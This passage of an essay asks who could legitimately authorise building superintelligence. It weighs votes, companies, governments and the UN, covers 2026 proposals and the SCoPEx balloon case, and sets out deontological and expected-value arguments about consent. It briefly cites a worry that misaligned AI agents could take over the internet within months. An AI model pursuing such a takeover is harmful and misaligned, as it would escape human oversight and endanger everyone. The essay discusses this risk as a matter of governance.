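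Accountability means that others can question, remove or punish the decision-makers. A minister who approves an unsafe bridge may face an inquiry, lose her seat or go to prison, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful.

### A vote that nobody can repeat

Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, disliked the results and repealed the amendment in 1933. Democracies depend heavily on being able to reverse their decisions like this. Suppose an electorate judges a policy wrongly one time in four. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets the policy wrong in three votes in a row is 0.25<sup>3</sup>, or one in 64. Real voters often repeat their mistakes, so the true chance is higher, but each new vote gives them another opportunity to notice. The prospect of another vote also gives the losing side a reason to accept the result.

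If voters approved a superintelligence that killed everyone, they could not vote again, so the one-in-four chance of error would never shrink. Nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or be held accountable, so all authorisation and scrutiny must happen before the launch. For the same reason, a bare majority seems too little. Many countries require more than that to change their constitutions, even though those changes can be reversed.

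A successful launch might also be impossible to reverse. A single company or government that controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore every later election. Some smaller steps are already irreversible. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that in December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a large AI model that anyone may download, modify and run on their own hardware. Once people have copies of such a model, no government can recall it.

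Elections may also come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Americans elected a new Congress that November and will not elect another until November 2028, so that entire period falls between two elections.

Waiting to build superintelligence is easier to undo than building it, because an electorate that refuses it this year can approve it next year. But people who die in the meantime can't benefit from a later approval, and a ban could outlast the reasons for it. Voters could reduce both problems by approving one stage of development at a time and making any ban expire unless they renewed it. Approving in stages only works if outsiders can see when one stage ends and can stop the next.

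### Companies, governments and a world body

No existing institution represents everyone whom superintelligence would endanger. The table uses a world population of 8 billion.

| Who decides | Who chooses the decision-maker | Who faces the risk without a say |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company | Founders, directors and shareholders | Almost everyone, including most of its customers |
| The US government | American voters | The 96 per cent of humanity outside the country, and American children |
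| The United States and China together | American voters and the Chinese Communist Party | The 78 per cent of humanity elsewhere, most people in China, and American children |
| The UN General Assembly | The governments of 193 countries | Children, and people who cannot vote their governments out |

#### Companies

Customers don't authorise a company to build superintelligence by buying its products, though the company might claim they do. A purchase is an agreement between a buyer and a seller, and it gives the seller no authority over anyone else. A customer who changes her mind about superintelligence can cancel her subscription, but she will face the same danger as before. Markets also give richer people more influence, which is reasonable for allocating cars but not for deciding who lives.

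Investors get better treatment than the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who dislikes that risk can keep her money, but neither she nor anyone else can decline the risk to their lives.

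#### Governments

An elected government has a much stronger claim to authority, at least over its own citizens, and the American government has already used its power over AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. The government could presumably impose longer suspensions and delays.

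A government has much less authority over foreigners than over its own citizens. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2024 with about 77 million votes, from slightly under 1 per cent of humanity. Under international law, a state should not let activities on its territory cause serious damage to its neighbours. In 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farms in the state of Washington. Nobody has applied that rule to a chance of extinction, but a rule that protects farms should presumably protect people's lives too.

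OpenAI wants democratic processes to settle choices about advanced AI. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it adds that the United States is particularly well placed to help shape global governance, because its government has classified intelligence, technical expertise and secure computing facilities. These are good reasons to think that American officials would be competent, but they do not show that people in Brazil or Nigeria have authorised those officials to decide.

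*The perpetual technological cage* states the foreigners' complaint that, without a global consensus, everyone would bear the risks of superintelligence but only some would benefit. A country could partly answer this by promising foreigners a share of the benefits, but they would have to trust it to keep the promise after it had become far more powerful than they were.

An agreement between the United States and China could be very effective, since the leading developers are in those two countries, but it would cover only about 22 per cent of humanity and leave everyone else without a say. The two governments could gain wider support by inviting other countries to join, as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nearly every country eventually signed that treaty, although many still resent the privileges it gave to five of them.

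#### A world body

The UN General Assembly includes almost every country, but it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Countries with about 8 per cent of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. The Assembly also has little power to enforce its resolutions, so it could do little to stop a launch. The Security Council is less representative but has more power to enforce its decisions. However, the United States and China can each veto those decisions, so the Council could not restrain either country. A worldwide referendum would avoid the unequal weighting, but many governments do not allow free votes on anything important.

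#### Children and future people

Children cannot vote under any of these arrangements, though parents can vote with their children's interests in mind. People not yet born depend entirely on others to speak for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot overrule them.

A similar guardian for superintelligence would face an unusual problem, because the decision might determine whether there are any future people to represent. The guardian would have someone to represent only if the impersonal view is right and the person-affecting view is wrong, so appointing one would mean taking a side in that moral dispute.

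### Whose values define the risk

Any of these bodies would need advice from people who study human extinction, who are also a small group. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field rests on values that few people share. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it: that there is value in turning people into longer-lived and more capable beings (transhumanism), that we should seek the greatest possible sum of wellbeing (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything that happens now (strong longtermism).

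Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these beliefs are unusual is suggestive. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Another survey, of 760 members of a transhumanist association, found that 90 per cent were men and that the typical member was in his early thirties. That survey dates from 2007 and did not specifically cover researchers on existential risk. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider public would accept transhumanist ideas. They are more convincing when they observe that the main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and that very rich donors pay for much of the work.

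The researchers' values matter because they affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's early definitions of existential risk include a permanent failure to develop advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under these definitions, a world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. A permanent public refusal of superintelligence might then be one of the disasters to avoid. Voters could agree with a researcher who holds this view about every fact and still think the future he would try to prevent is a good one.

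One reply is that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. Cremer and Kemp concede this, writing that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". The early opponents of the slave trade were also an unrepresentative minority, and they were right. Häggström calls Bostrom an elitist, but that doesn't identify an error in Bostrom's calculations.

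But defending the argument, as the reply does, doesn't give anyone the right to act on it. British abolitionists spent decades persuading the public and Parliament before Parliament voted to end the slave trade. Cremer and Kemp worry mainly that a few people will act without first persuading others. They note that Toby Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the century, yet in his policy recommendations he favours research on making AGI safe over delaying it or asking citizens what they want. A reader who values caution more than technological progress might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same estimate.

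Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of how bad it would be, and letting far more people judge which risks are worth taking. The separation works fairly well for superintelligence, since a utilitarian and a Catholic can use the same evidence to estimate the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even risk, however, depends on what a very long life, great wealth or an unborn generation is worth. Specialists can calculate it for any set of values, but they have no special authority to choose the values.

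### What campaigners, companies and governments propose

#### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Even with that scientific consensus, the ban would continue until the public agreed too. Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as simply requiring adequate safety measures, which covers the scientific condition but omits the need for public agreement.

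The statement does not define strong public buy-in, which could mean a referendum in every country, a vote in the US Congress or a run of favourable opinion polls. Campaigners are poorly placed to judge when the public has agreed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that "We did", but the institute had asked only Americans. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development. On another question in the same survey, about three times as many people supported letting companies go ahead. Developers would have at least as strong a motive to exaggerate support, so someone independent of both sides would have to measure it.

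#### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They do not call for a stop or a pause. They write that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

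Such tools would be valuable whoever used them, because a public vote to slow down achieves nothing if nobody can check that developers have obeyed it. But the request leaves open whether companies, governments or voters would decide when to use them.

#### Amodei's essays

Amodei went further in September and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

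Amodei calls the middle step "Democratic Coordination", but it consists mainly of agreements between companies in democracies, with governments helping where the law would block those agreements. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, but wouldn't decide how much danger those commitments should allow. Amodei also writes that a slower pace would allow more time for public deliberation, and that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which is less than a say in whether companies build superintelligence.

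Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that hold everyone to the present pace. Such rules may still be good, but the company's interest in them is a good reason for somebody else to write them.

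Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), answers part of this criticism by proposing legislation. The laws would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace. Congress would pass these laws and voters could replace Congress, so the public would have considerably more control than under voluntary agreements.

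He still rules out a stop or pause, which voters might choose, as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgement to Anthropic. He also rejects comparing AI to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers and societies behave. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a ten per cent risk as fixed. It also makes the question of authority more pressing, because a company that can raise or lower everyone's risk bears more responsibility for it than one that only observes it.

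#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to develop standards among themselves.

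Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, Basu reports. A constitution normally limits those in power on behalf of the people they govern, but here the companies made the promises, will choose their own auditors and can withdraw without breaking any law. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes much of the text, which begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The four layers of control would show whether a company's safeguards worked as intended, but they do not set a level of risk at which the company would have to stop.

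The accord also covers only those who signed. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Bezos and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon released Ergo two months later. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn their promises into law, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

#### Trump's refusal and the response from China

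Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and exclude it from global governance. That reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei wants democracies to agree first and to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. An agreement that China had helped to write would be more legitimate and probably easier to reach.

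Trump has a better claim to make this decision than any company. Americans elected him, he gave a public reason, and voters and Congress can respond. But a government that declines to forbid something has not authorised it on its citizens' behalf. Governments fail to ban things because they are busy, divided or badly informed, so a developer can't treat every gap in the law as permission from the public.

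#### Since October 2026

The American elections of November 2026 came closest to a public verdict. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This was still far from a decision about superintelligence. Voters worried about their electricity bills could give the same answer as voters who feared extinction, and nobody asked either group how much risk to allow. The new majority has not even settled who in Congress should handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel because it would take power from their own committees.

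On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Under these limits, developers could pass each new capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. This is close to approving development in stages, and its legitimacy would depend on who judged whether the safeguards were adequate. On the same day, Phillips reports, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described this as halting development, which contradicts Amodei's essay. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.

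Senator Bernie Sanders wants voters' representatives to make a much larger decision. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced systems. He plans to reintroduce it in January. If it passed, elected politicians would have refused superintelligence for the time being, officials would write the safety rules, and a later Congress could repeal the ban. Foreigners would have had no vote on it, but they have much less reason to object when another country decides not to endanger them.

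### The SCoPEx balloon test

Scientists have already abandoned one experiment largely because the public had not agreed to it. Harvard researchers planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to study solar geoengineering. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would have released at most about two kilograms of mineral dust, and instruments would have measured how the particles behaved. The direct danger was negligible. Even if they used sulphate instead, the researchers expected to release less of it than an airliner does in a minute of flight.

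Harvard researchers planned the first flight of their geoengineering experiment for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, part of the homeland of the indigenous Sámi people. The flight would only test the equipment and would not release anything. That February, the Sámi Council, a federation of Sámi organisations from four countries, wrote an open letter against it with three Swedish environmental groups. The groups complained that the organisers had consulted neither the Sámi nor the Swedish public, and that Harvard had filled its advisory committee almost entirely with Americans. They also argued that geoengineering could have catastrophic effects and would weaken the pressure to cut emissions.

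The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that ran the launch site, cancelled the flight in March. Harvard's committee recommended that the researchers first find out what people in Sweden thought. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The Sámi Council had no legal veto, and the wider Swedish public never voted. The Council succeeded because the launch company and the committee gave way. Its members objected less to the flight than to the programme it would begin. Supporters of the experiment found this unreasonable because they thought a test that released nothing would harm nobody. But the early steps of a programme are often the only ones that outsiders can stop. The same is true of AI, where each new model may be harmless and still bring a dangerous one closer.

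Critics of the cancellation think the world lost useful knowledge. The measurements could just as easily have shown that geoengineering was too dangerous to use as that it would work. People in hot, poor countries, who might gain most from a cooler planet, had no more say in the cancellation than the Sámi had in the original plan. A small group can speak for itself about the risks it faces, but that doesn't entitle it to speak for everyone who might benefit.

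The cancellation may also have discouraged others from asking permission. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide without seeking the government's permission, and Mexico then announced a ban on such experiments. If a refusal binds only the people who ask, it stops only careful researchers, so a right to refuse needs a law that applies to careless ones too.

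The case for letting a small group stop SCoPEx was weak because the experiment put nobody in danger, whereas superintelligence would endanger everyone and its objectors may well be a majority. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken launch, since another team could still fly the SCoPEx experiment next year.

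## Whether a large enough benefit can override the lack of consent

A developer could admit that most people oppose superintelligence and that nobody has authorised a launch, but still argue that the benefits are too large to give up. People sometimes accept such arguments. For example, firefighters may pull down a house against its owner's wishes if the fire would otherwise destroy the town. Whether the benefits could justify a launch in the same way depends on how a refusal should count against a benefit, and there are four main answers to that question.

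### Four ways to count a refusal

Someone who relies on expected value alone treats public opinion as one input to the calculation. If a poll shows that few people want to live for centuries, success is worth less than Bostrom assumed. Once the calculation reflects that, the refusal gives no further reason against building. The best argument for this approach is that people can die because a refusal was respected, and their lives matter as much as any others. The approach is hardest to defend when the margin is narrow. If the break-even risk is 20.1 per cent and the real risk is 20 per cent, it implies that the developer should launch even if everybody else on Earth objects.

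Others treat refusal as an absolute constraint. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, and the strictest allow no exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The best reason to be this strict about superintelligence is that its promised benefits have no obvious limit, so if a large enough promise could lift the constraint, a developer could lift it just by promising more.

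But suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone, only a superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk can deflect it, and a majority refuses that risk. Absolutists would have to let everyone die, including the people who wanted to take the chance. They must also decide how likely a harm has to be before the constraint applies, a problem that deontologists have only recently begun to study. If the cut-off were 1 per cent per release, developers could release 35 systems with a risk of 0.9 per cent each, for a total risk of 27 per cent.

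Most people would deflect the asteroid. Threshold deontologists agree, because they hold that a constraint is binding only until obeying it would be disastrous. Beyond that point, they judge an act by its consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand if the threshold lies somewhere in between. This view explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, without requiring anyone to obey a constraint when doing so would end the world.

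Threshold deontology's weakness is that nobody can say where the threshold is. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary and added only to save the theory from devastating counterexamples. Thresholds also produce strange results. If torturing an innocent man is permitted only when it saves at least a thousand people, and 999 are in danger, somebody could make the torture permissible by pushing one more person into danger.

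The remaining approach includes the harms of overriding a refusal in the expected-value calculation. A project without public support may provoke sabotage or war, or continue in secret with fewer safety checks. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add that when groups lobby for opposing policies, much of what they spend cancels out. These harms give even someone who cares only about outcomes a reason to heed a refusal. But they depend on how much trouble the objectors can cause, not on how good their objections are. A refusal from a government with nuclear weapons would count for far more than one from a government without them. If a developer could launch before anyone could react, the harms would disappear, so this approach can give developers a reason to act in secret.

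### Four cases

To compare these approaches, suppose that the choice is now or never, that a failed launch would kill everyone, and that a successful one would save everyone alive from a death they would otherwise face. If only deaths count, the break-even risk is 50 per cent. Someone who considered only this calculation would launch in all four cases below.

For the threshold approach, let k be the number of deaths a launch must prevent to justify causing the death of one person who refused. The deaths of people who agreed to the risk count only once. If p is the risk of extinction and s is the share of humanity that refuses, a launch is permissible when

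1 − p ≥ p × [s × k + (1 − s)].

The table shows the highest value of k that would still permit a launch. Launching would be a bad bet if the chance of it provoking a conflict that killed everyone were higher than the figure in the last column.

| Case | Absolute constraint | Threshold: highest k that permits a launch | Refusal as a cost: chance of fatal conflict that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
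| 20% risk, an informed two-thirds agree | Permitted only if a majority's consent is enough | 10 | 38% |
| 0.1% risk, two-thirds refuse | Forbidden | 1,500 | 50% |
| 20% risk, two-thirds refuse | Forbidden | 5.5 | 38% |
| 20% risk, one country with 4% of humanity agrees, the rest refuse | Forbidden | 4 | 38% |

The case with majority support is awkward for the absolutist, who defends the constraint by arguing that a launch wrongs each person who has not agreed to it. In that case, 2.7 billion people still have not agreed. An absolutist who accepts the vote anyway is relying on the authority of a fair collective decision rather than on consent.

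The 0.1 per cent risk is the hardest case for the view that refusal should always win. During a year spent trying to persuade people, about 62 million would die from ordinary causes, nearly eight times the 8 million expected deaths from launching. Even a threshold deontologist who required a thousand lives saved for each one taken would permit this launch, but only if the choice is now or never. If ten years of research would remove the risk completely, launching today would save only the roughly 620 million people who would otherwise die during the wait, and the highest required ratio of lives saved to lives taken (k) at which the launch is permissible would fall from 1,500 to about 115.

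With a 20 per cent risk and majority opposition, the limit is only 5.5. Anyone who thinks a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five accepts a k above 5 for that case. Most people would still condemn the surgeon if he could save ten, which implies a k above 10. If a k that high also applies to a launch, the launch is wrong even though the calculation favours it.

One country's approval hardly changes this, because more than 95 per cent of the expected deaths would be abroad. It does make conflict more likely, since foreign governments can retaliate in ways that unhappy citizens cannot. A 38 per cent chance of a conflict that killed everyone still seems far too high to expect. But if the benefits were smaller and the break-even risk were 25 per cent, a chance of about 6 per cent would rule out the launch.

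### Whether 170,000 deaths a day are an emergency

A threshold deontologist who defends a launch can argue that the world has already crossed the threshold, because about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, in which a dragon representing ageing eats thousands of people every day. People have grown so used to the dragon that they no longer see it as an emergency, and when they finally kill it, they regret not having acted sooner. The story doesn't include the risk at issue here, because their weapon doesn't have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in the kingdom.

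Habit is nevertheless a poor reason to accept so many deaths. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to correct for status quo bias. Someone who rejects a change should consider whether they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. If people already lived for centuries and could remove a 20 per cent risk of extinction only by introducing ageing, many would probably keep their long lives and take the risk. This suggests that ageing is worse than people tend to admit, but those long-lived people would surely expect a say in the decision too.

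A large number of deaths is not enough to make an emergency. Heart and circulatory diseases kill around 20 million people a year, but that does not permit a government to experiment on thousands of unwilling people to find a cure. If the number of deaths alone could justify lifting a constraint, ordinary mortality would already justify lifting nearly all constraints on medical research.

Emergencies usually excuse people from asking permission because there is no time to ask. A worldwide vote might take a year, and any deaths that advanced AI would have prevented during that year would be a real loss. But people were trying to build AGI for more than a decade before 2026, so there has been plenty of time to ask.

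The people in danger can also say whether they want to be rescued. A passer-by may break down the door of a burning house to save the people inside, but he may not push them out of the window if they call down that they would rather wait for a ladder. Old people have the most urgent interest in a cure for ageing, yet polls in the United States found that they were more worried about AI and less keen to speed it up than young people were.

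Superintelligence could still be needed in a real emergency. If an engineered pandemic were killing most of the people it infected and nothing else could stop it, the case would be much like the asteroid. Even if the requirement of consent were overridden then, it would not have to be overridden to prevent ordinary mortality, which humanity has survived throughout its history.

### Killing, letting die and creating a new danger

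A launch may not break the rule against killing some people to save more, although many people would say it does. Deontologists disagree about what makes such killings wrong, and two of their main explanations don't clearly forbid a launch.

One explanation is that killing is wrong when the killer intends the death, as a goal or as a means. AI developers knowingly risk deaths but don't intend them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on this view good enough consequences might justify the risk.

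Another version of deontology forbids using a person as a means without their consent. The surgeon who kills a healthy patient needs the patient's organs to save the others, but the deaths from a failed launch would not help to save anyone. This version also forbids using people's labour without permission, so its supporters might object more readily to training an AI on people's writing without asking than to a risk of killing them. That seems backwards, which suggests that a ban on using people doesn't fully explain why killing is wrong.

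The explanation that counts most clearly against a launch rests on the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Many philosophers think a bystander may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but may not set a trolley in motion towards one person to save five. Ageing is like the trolley that is already moving, and launching superintelligence to stop it would be like setting a second trolley in motion towards everybody.

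A death caused by AI need not be worse for the victim than a death from cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that the philosopher Warren Quinn thought the difference between causing and allowing harm affects whether conduct is justified, but denied that causing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. On his view, a developer who causes a death needs a stronger justification than one who fails to prevent it. His reason was that people's bodies and minds belong to them. If others were allowed to destroy someone's body whenever the total benefit was large enough, her body would not really be hers.

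Critics reply that the distinction between causing a death and allowing one has no moral importance. Someone who watches a baby drown in a puddle, when he could easily lift it out, seems as bad as someone who holds its head under. If the critics are right, k should be 1, and a favourable calculation would justify a launch unless the public's refusal counted for some other reason. Much of the disagreement over launching with a 20 per cent risk and majority opposition is about whether causing a death is much harder to justify than allowing one.

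A defender of launching might also say that AI would only bring forward deaths that were coming anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rescuer tied to a falling victim who will drag him down. Some deontologists think the rescuer may cut the rope because the victim is about to die regardless. But that victim has seconds left, whereas the average person has about 40 years. If it were enough that the victim would die eventually, any murder would be permissible.

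### When rivals will build it anyway

A single company cannot eliminate the risk on its own. Suppose its rivals will build superintelligence whether or not it joins them, and there is a 25 per cent chance that this kills everyone if it stays out. If the company joins them, shares its safety methods and persuades them to test their systems for longer, the total risk falls to 20 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, its entry would save 400 million lives in expectation.

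The company has nevertheless created some of the remaining risk. If its own system accounts for 4 of the 20 percentage points, the company has reduced the danger from its rivals by 9 points, from 25 to 16, and added 4. In expectation, it causes 320 million deaths and prevents 720 million, little more than two for each death it causes. That looks like a clear case of killing some people to save more.

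The company's case differs from the surgeon's because the people its system endangers are also the people it protects. The surgeon kills a healthy patient to save others, whereas the company's entry lowers everyone's chance of being killed. Each person therefore has a good reason to welcome that entry, provided nobody can stop the company's rivals.

The argument excuses entering the race, but not the 20 per cent risk that everyone still faces without having agreed to it. If a gang were playing Russian roulette with hostages and a newcomer persuaded them to use a revolver with five chambers instead of four, he would have helped the hostages. But they would still have a gun to their heads, and he would have no excuse for getting in the way of the police.

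A company that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals therefore cannot consistently resist an effective agreement to stop every company, including itself. Amodei claims that a complete stop to AI development is infeasible, which, if true, supports the argument from rivals. His claim that a stop is also undesirable needs a separate defence, because if everyone could stop together, Anthropic would no longer be choosing between its own system and a more dangerous one.

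The argument also doesn't excuse moving faster than is necessary to make the race safer. If a company could reduce the total risk by staying slightly behind the leaders, fear of its rivals wouldn't justify overtaking them. The same applies to a country that launches against the rest of the world's wishes because it fears another will launch first. It may have to keep up with that country, but it still owes everyone else a serious attempt at an agreement.

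The company also has to be right about its own effect on the risk. Suppose its entry would either lower the total risk by 5 percentage points or speed up the race and raise the risk by 10. It should join only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the risk will fall. Founders are poorly placed to judge this, because people who start an AI company usually believe they will be more careful than their rivals. They may be right to distrust those rivals, but their entry also adds to the competition the rivals face.

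### What people may ask of a democracy

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with how well humanity's long-term future goes, could also claim that the stakes justify overriding the public, but Shulman and Thornley advise them not to. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the world, and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would quickly lose most of its citizens' support.

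They want longtermists to promote ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They propose a set of American programmes against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If the programmes lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted by 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit would be $646 billion. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the benefits would still exceed the costs if the programmes reduced the risk by about two-thirds as much.

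Citizens may also be willing to pay for projects that would mainly help future generations, such as refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists may try to persuade people to give more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should not press governments to spend more than citizens would support, even in private, and even after governments have funded everything that passes the test.

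One of their reasons is respect for fellow citizens' preferences. Another is that people who fear what longtermists would do with power will try to keep them out of government, which would be worse for both present and future generations. Critics reply that cost-benefit analysis bores voters and repels some. That is a good reason to argue for a policy in other terms, which the rule allows because it restricts only the policies longtermists ask for.

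#### Whether the rule binds those who want to go faster

Anyone who wants to build superintelligence quickly is also asking people alive today to accept an enormous cost. If a life is valued at the same $7 million, a 20 per cent risk of death costs each American $1.4 million. Cost-benefit analysis could still favour a launch if people valued the extra years of life at more than that. But the valuation would have to be their own and include what they would pay to avoid human extinction, because Shulman and Thornley count moral commitments as well as private interests.

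As written, the rule has two gaps that an AI company could use. First, it covers what people ask governments to do, but a company spending private money may want the government only to leave it alone. Second, Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. The American government has allowed rapid AI development for years, so the policy is acceptable by that definition, although this shows only that voters have tolerated it.

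The reasons behind the rule apply to AI companies at least as strongly as to longtermists. A longtermist has to persuade elected politicians before imposing any burden on the public, but a company can impose a risk of death without persuading anyone. People have as much reason to fear unaccountable power in a company as in a government department. It would be odd to forbid longtermists to raise taxes to protect humanity's survival while letting developers endanger it without asking the public.

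The rule also limits opponents of AI. Shulman and Thornley say that a government devoted to future generations might impose burdens on people alive today, including very cautious regulation of technology that could cause them to miss out on cures. Campaigners who want a long ban for the sake of unborn people would therefore have to convince living citizens first. Polls suggest that many Americans are already willing to wait until superintelligence is safe, though far fewer want a permanent ban.

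Further persuasion might make people more cautious. In a study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked participants to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Developers often promise such a future, which gives people a reason to think extinction would be worse.

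### A moral parliament

A person may be unsure whether to accept a constraint against imposing risk without consent, a calculation that counts only people alive today, or one that also counts future generations (the impersonal view). If she multiplied each theory's result by her confidence in it, the theory with the largest numbers would usually determine her choice, even if she thought it was almost certainly wrong. For example, if she gave the impersonal view a 1 per cent chance of being right and counted 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people, that view would add 10<sup>14</sup> lives to the calculation, or 12,500 times the present population.

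A moral parliament avoids this. Each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Delegates for a theory with 1 per cent of the seats can still win concessions on what matters most to that theory, but they cannot dictate everything. Bostrom told critics of his paper that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it should settle when to launch.

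Suppose the person-affecting view has 40 per cent of the seats in a moral parliament, the impersonal view has 30 per cent, and people who demand consent have the other 30 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent and research is lowering it by a tenth each year, even the person-affecting delegates would wait eight months on Bostrom's figures, or about 11 years using the world's actual death rate. The impersonal delegates would wait until further research hardly reduced the risk, and the remaining delegates would wait for the public to agree. No delegate would vote for an immediate launch. A permanent ban would also fail, because the person-affecting and impersonal delegates want the benefits eventually.

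The obvious compromise is to delay the launch, work hard on safety and hold a public vote before launching. Because a launch can't be undone, approving it should require a larger majority of delegates than extending the delay. In return for a longer wait, the person-affecting delegates could demand heavy spending on ordinary medical research into ageing, which might save some of the people who would otherwise die during the delay. The other delegates would have little reason to refuse, since this research doesn't endanger humanity or require anyone to accept a risk of extinction.

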